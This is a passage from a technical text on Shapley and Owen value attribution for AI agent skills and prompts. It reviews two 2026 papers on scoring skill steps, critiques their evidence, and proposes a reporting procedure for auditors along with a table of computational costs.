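Two papers on *agent skills* show what fixing the boundaries involves in practice. An agent skill is a file of written instructions that an AI agent loads to do a certain kind of task. Its steps are a natural choice of players for Shapley attribution because a developer can keep, rewrite or delete each one.

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each skill into fixed steps by hand, taking care not to break up connected code. Their "boundary-adaptive" method adapts the choice of coalitions to test, not the boundaries between steps. It starts with the empty skill, the complete skill, each step alone and each coalition with one step missing. It then favours untested coalitions that differ by one step from many tested ones, because each such neighbour yields another marginal contribution.

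In a trial with ten steps, 99 versions of the skill gave 206 marginal contributions this way, compared with 130 from random orders, including 15 repeats. Liu and colleagues also computed exact scores for three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, which took 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. Their method came closer to the exact scores than the other estimators on the same small budgets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method's estimates are biased and intend them for ranking.

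They also report that removing the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered the success rate faster than removing steps chosen by simpler measures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test averages the same coalition scores that produced the Shapley values. Each version also ran on only three tasks, so its success rate could take just four values. Nobody tried dividing the skills into steps differently, so the results can't show whether the same instructions would still rank highest.

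In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the document by fixed rules instead of by hand. Without using a model, a program turns each top-level list item into a unit, keeps the document's sections as a hierarchy, and records which units depend on others. An instruction that uses a script, for example, can be present only if the script is.

Their orders add required units first and keep each section together, as in Eyal Winter's 1989 extension of the Owen value to several levels. A section's score is the sum of its units' scores. By the telescoping argument above, this sum also equals the average effect of adding the whole section, unless the program interrupts a section to respect a dependency or stops an order early to save runs.

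The dependencies prevent nonsense, but they also shift credit. Suppose a script and the instruction that uses it are worth 1 together and nothing apart. The script must come first, so it always scores 0, and the instruction gets the full 1. Yet deleting the script because of its score would lose the full value of 1. The scores also depend on how orders are drawn. If y requires x, while z is free, the sampler used by Li and colleagues draws the order z, x, y half the time and each of the other two permitted orders a quarter of the time. They state that a different sampler would define different values.

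On four benchmarks, the unit scores added up to between 95% and 104% of the measured gain from the skill's content. Contributions within one order add up automatically, so this mainly checks for errors from sampling and early stopping. A better test used artificial skills with known answers, including two redundant units and two that worked only together. The method recovered every unit's role, while measuring the effect of leaving out each unit gave both redundant units a score of zero.

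The scores also helped with editing. An editor that used them shortened the four skills to an average of 69% of their original length, and the success rate on tasks not used in the scoring fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points. None of the four changes in success rate was statistically significant. The paper calls the shortening "lossless", which is too strong, because the data on the mathematics benchmark are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8.

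### Choosing the grouping after seeing the scores

Li and colleagues' program fixes the units before the model runs. Other methods, including that of Zhou and colleagues and the image explainers with a fixed budget, let the model's output help determine the groups. This can efficiently find influential parts of an input, but it gives the analyst more ways to reach a preferred answer.

A grouping can depend on scores without being manipulated. If the auditor fixes the splitting rule, the budget and the stopping point in advance, another person can repeat the procedure and get the same groups, apart from sampling error. Li and colleagues score units on one set of tasks and test the resulting edits on another. As a further safeguard, an auditor of many loan decisions could likewise choose the groups using half of the applications and report scores for the other half. A single refusal can't be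 split this way, so the auditor has to fix the rule beforehand.

### A reporting procedure

The following procedure would let a reader see how far a conclusion depends on the grouping.

1. **Declare the game.** Before computing any scores, write down the players, the reference, the score scale and the claim to be tested, and give a dated copy to somebody outside the audited organisation.
2. **Report at least two nested levels.** Every coarse group should be a union of finer players, such as paragraphs made of sentences.
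3. **Report merged minus summed scores.** A large gap for any group warns readers not to add up the finer scores themselves.
4. **Add alone and left-out effects.** Neither effect changes when the auditor regroups the other players.
5. **Report the range of ranks.** Declare a set of reasonable groupings and give the highest and lowest rank of each player named in a claim, along with the number of players ranked.
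6. **Write "tied" where the evidence doesn't support an order.**

In the last step, an auditor who samples orders can test whether two players are tied. The auditor takes the difference between their contributions in each order and applies the 1.96 threshold that Caraker and colleagues use across retrained models. About 5% of truly tied pairs will still appear to differ, and 49 words form 1,176 pairs, so testing only the pairs that the report mentions is safer. The auditor should also write "tied" when the declared groupings disagree about which player ranks higher, and give that disagreement as the reason.

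Suppose the auditor of the fraud filter declares two groupings, one with four separate words and one that merges "wire transfer". With four separate words, "lottery" ranks first and "urgent" joint second. With the phrase merged, "urgent" ranks joint first and "lottery" last of three. The merged phrase also scores 0.5 less than the sum of its words' separate scores. Because "urgent" and "lottery" swap order between the groupings, the auditor should report them as tied. The auditor can still state that removing "urgent" from the message lowers the filter's score by 3, and that removing "lottery" lowers it by 1.2.

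The procedure provides no way to determine which groupings are reasonable, so an interested party could declare only those whose results agree. Letting the other side add a few groupings to the list would help and need not take much extra work.

| Calculation | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Exact scores for five players | 32 |
| Exact scores for ten players | 1,024 |
| Exact scores for any coarser grouping of those ten players | None beyond the 1,024 |
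| Alone and left-out effects for 49 words | 100 |
| Shapley values for 49 words from 1,000 random orders | About 50,000 |
| Owen values for 49 words from 1,000 permitted orders | About 50,000 |

The method in the third row makes it practical to compute the range of ranks. If a text consists of ten consecutive spans, there are 512 ways to join neighbouring spans into larger ones. Every coalition needed for these groupings is among the 1,024 that the auditor has already run, so the auditor can calculate the ranks under all 512 groupings, and the exact gaps between merged and summed scores, without running the model again. The stored results also include the effect of each of the ten spans on its own and when left out.

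Computing exact Owen values for words requires evaluating many coalitions. In Mohammadi's flight question, one of the ten spans has eight words. Combining every subset of those words with every set of the other nine spans gives 131,072 coalitions for that span alone, so sampling is the practical choice.

These counts assume one run per coalition. A model whose answers vary from run to run needs several, and each run of an agent may take a long series of actions. Li and colleagues calculate that ten orders of a 50-unit skill, tested on 40 tasks with two ways of removing text, would take 40,800 agent runs. Their shortcuts, which include using only eight tasks for each order, reduce this to about 1,900. An auditor limited to 100 runs for a 49-word prompt should report the alone and left-out effects and omit the Shapley ranking of words.
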